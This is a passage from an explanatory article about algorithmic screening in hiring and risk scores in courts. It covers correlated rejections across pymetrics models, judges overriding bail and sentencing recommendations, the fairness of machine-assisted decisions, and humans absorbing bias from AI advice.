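The researchers also counted the people whom the models rejected for every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average across the data, the figure would have been 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. But when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average, they still found more people rejected for every position than independence predicts, at every number of applications.

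Some of this repetition came from the system's design. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application the person made in that period. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one employer, and an applicant to two positions that shared a model got the same score for both.

Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers ran the stored results of 939 people through 495 models, and even the least successful person passed 52 of them, though passing only moved an application on to a human recruiter. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their own choices through other applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

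### Would human recruiters reject the same people too?

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this excess of total rejections may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening. They made the same calculation with data from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment and found about as many total rejections as they would expect if employers decided independently. For example, of 124 invented applicants with ten applications each, 3.2% heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 6.4%. The difference is about four applicants, and the dataset as a whole is close to what independent decisions would produce.

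But employers had little reason to agree about the invented applicants, because the experimenters assigned names and other traits at random and made the résumés about equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues also had to construct their "applicants" by grouping different résumés that shared a name and several other traits. Real applicants differ in skill and experience, and they bring those differences to every employer they apply to.

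Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. Every employer has its own recruiter, who rejects strong applicants 20% of the time and weak ones 80% of the time, independently of the others. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the method used in the study predicts that 0.1% of people will fail at all ten employers. The true figure is:

½ × 0.8¹⁰ + ½ × 0.2¹⁰ = 5.4%

That is about 55 times the prediction, even though no two employers share an algorithm. The excess in the pymetrics data could likewise come from real differences between applicants, from games that score the same people inaccurately each time, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow similar real applicants through some employers that share a vendor and others that don't. So far, the study shows that one vendor's models often reject the same people, but it doesn't show that human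 recruiters would do so less often. Its evidence of adverse impact doesn't depend on this comparison.

### When judges get a risk score

A person who makes the final decision could stop a shared mistake from spreading, but only if she overrides the algorithm in the right cases. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from courts.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and below the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people who received it. Overall,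 the scores did not change the share of nonviolent offenders who were locked up, and there was no robust evidence that they changed the rate of reoffending.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides a score may therefore be pursuing a different aim rather than predicting badly. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

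Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities in the state as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

A change in Kentucky's bail law offers a way to separate the effect of advice from the effect of information. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the state scored defendants' risk from 0 to 24, but judges learned only whether it was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In the months before, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of such cases.

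Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about half, even though the score hadn't changed. She suggests that judges became more lenient because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. But some judges may not have looked at the risk levels before the law required it. To account for this, Albright (2025) lowers the estimate to 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

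The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less often. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher. The actual gap was 9.3 points. These figures are less certain than the main result because they come from the 2024 version, and the abstract and outline of the 2025 version no longer include the racial comparison.

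*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city made bail decisions more accurate by overriding an algorithm. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges who released more people wouldn't look worse for that reason alone. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% of them would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

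The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. One vivid case seems to have affected how they saw the next defendant, which fits the availability heuristic.

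A court could gain by letting only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. The best judges were about as experienced as the others, with similar demographics and politics. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Identifying them required court records and a way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Few employers could do the same for their recruiters.

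### Why a fair score can lead to an unfair decision

Developers often leave race and sex out of a model to make its advice fair. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can make decisions less fair when the person receiving the advice knows the applicant's group and has false beliefs about it.

Suppose an employer believes that, among people with the same qualifications, group A deserves an average score of 60 and group B deserves 50. In fact, the groups are equally large and both deserve 60. An accurate model that ignores group gives everyone with those qualifications a score of 60. The employer expected an average of 55, so she concludes that her estimates were five points too low and raises them to 65 and 55. Her overall average is now correct, but the ten-point gap remains. If the model reported a separate average for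 each group, she would see 60 for both and could drop her false belief.

Gillis and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate how test-takers had scored in mathematics. Participants saw each person's age, sex and education, plus the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates overall, although the women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the gap was too small to detect. The researchers call these results preliminary. They also found that participants had misunderstood how education and age related to the scores of each sex, rather than simply marking women down.

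Hiding group membership from the employer as well would work for a résumé but not at a bail hearing. A model that treats groups differently may be unlawful.

### Catching a bias from a model

People can also pick up a bias from a model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with biased AI made people more biased. The effect was significantly larger than that of interacting with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference both to AI's tendency to amplify biases and to how people perceive AI.

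A model could amplify a bias in the decisions it learns from. Suppose recruiters choosing between a man and an equally good woman pick the man 53 times in 100. A model trained to predict their choices from gender alone makes the fewest errors by picking the man every time. If recruiters then move even slightly towards the model's answers, their decisions will be more biased than the ones it learned from.

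In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people chose job candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice. When they received recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). This suggests that a human reviewer may provide little protection against a biased model.

This seems to conflict with the evidence from courts, where judges often ignored algorithms' advice. But judges have experience, facts that the algorithm lacks and aims of their own, while a participant choosing between similar strangers in an experiment has little reason to resist a suggestion. A hurried recruiter who has read only the top of a résumé may be more like the participant in the experiment.

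### One place to repair

Mullainathan argues that algorithms are easier to fix than people. His argument is stronger when many employers share an algorithm, because one repair can reach them all. Sharing also makes faults easier to find. Researchers could run 939 people through 495 pymetrics models, which they could never have done with 495 recruiters.

Even so, an employer sees only its own applicants and can't tell whether other employers are rejecting the same people. The vendor can, but it may not want to publish what it finds. Bommasani and colleagues could check because pymetrics agreed to give them access, and they worry that results like theirs will discourage other companies from doing the same. They recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

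The fault must also be in a part that the clients share. If a pymetrics game were unfair to one group, changing the game could help applicants to every position that used it. But each model also learned from one client's employees, and if that client had chosen an unrepresentative group of 50, correcting the choice would help only its own applicants. When people make the final decision, the repair must also change what they do, and Kentucky's judges responded differently to the same recommendation.

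Removing bias between groups doesn't help an individual whom the model scores too low for some other reason. She will still get the same low score from every employer that uses it. Employers could give such people another chance by interviewing a few rejected applicants at random, which would also help test the model.
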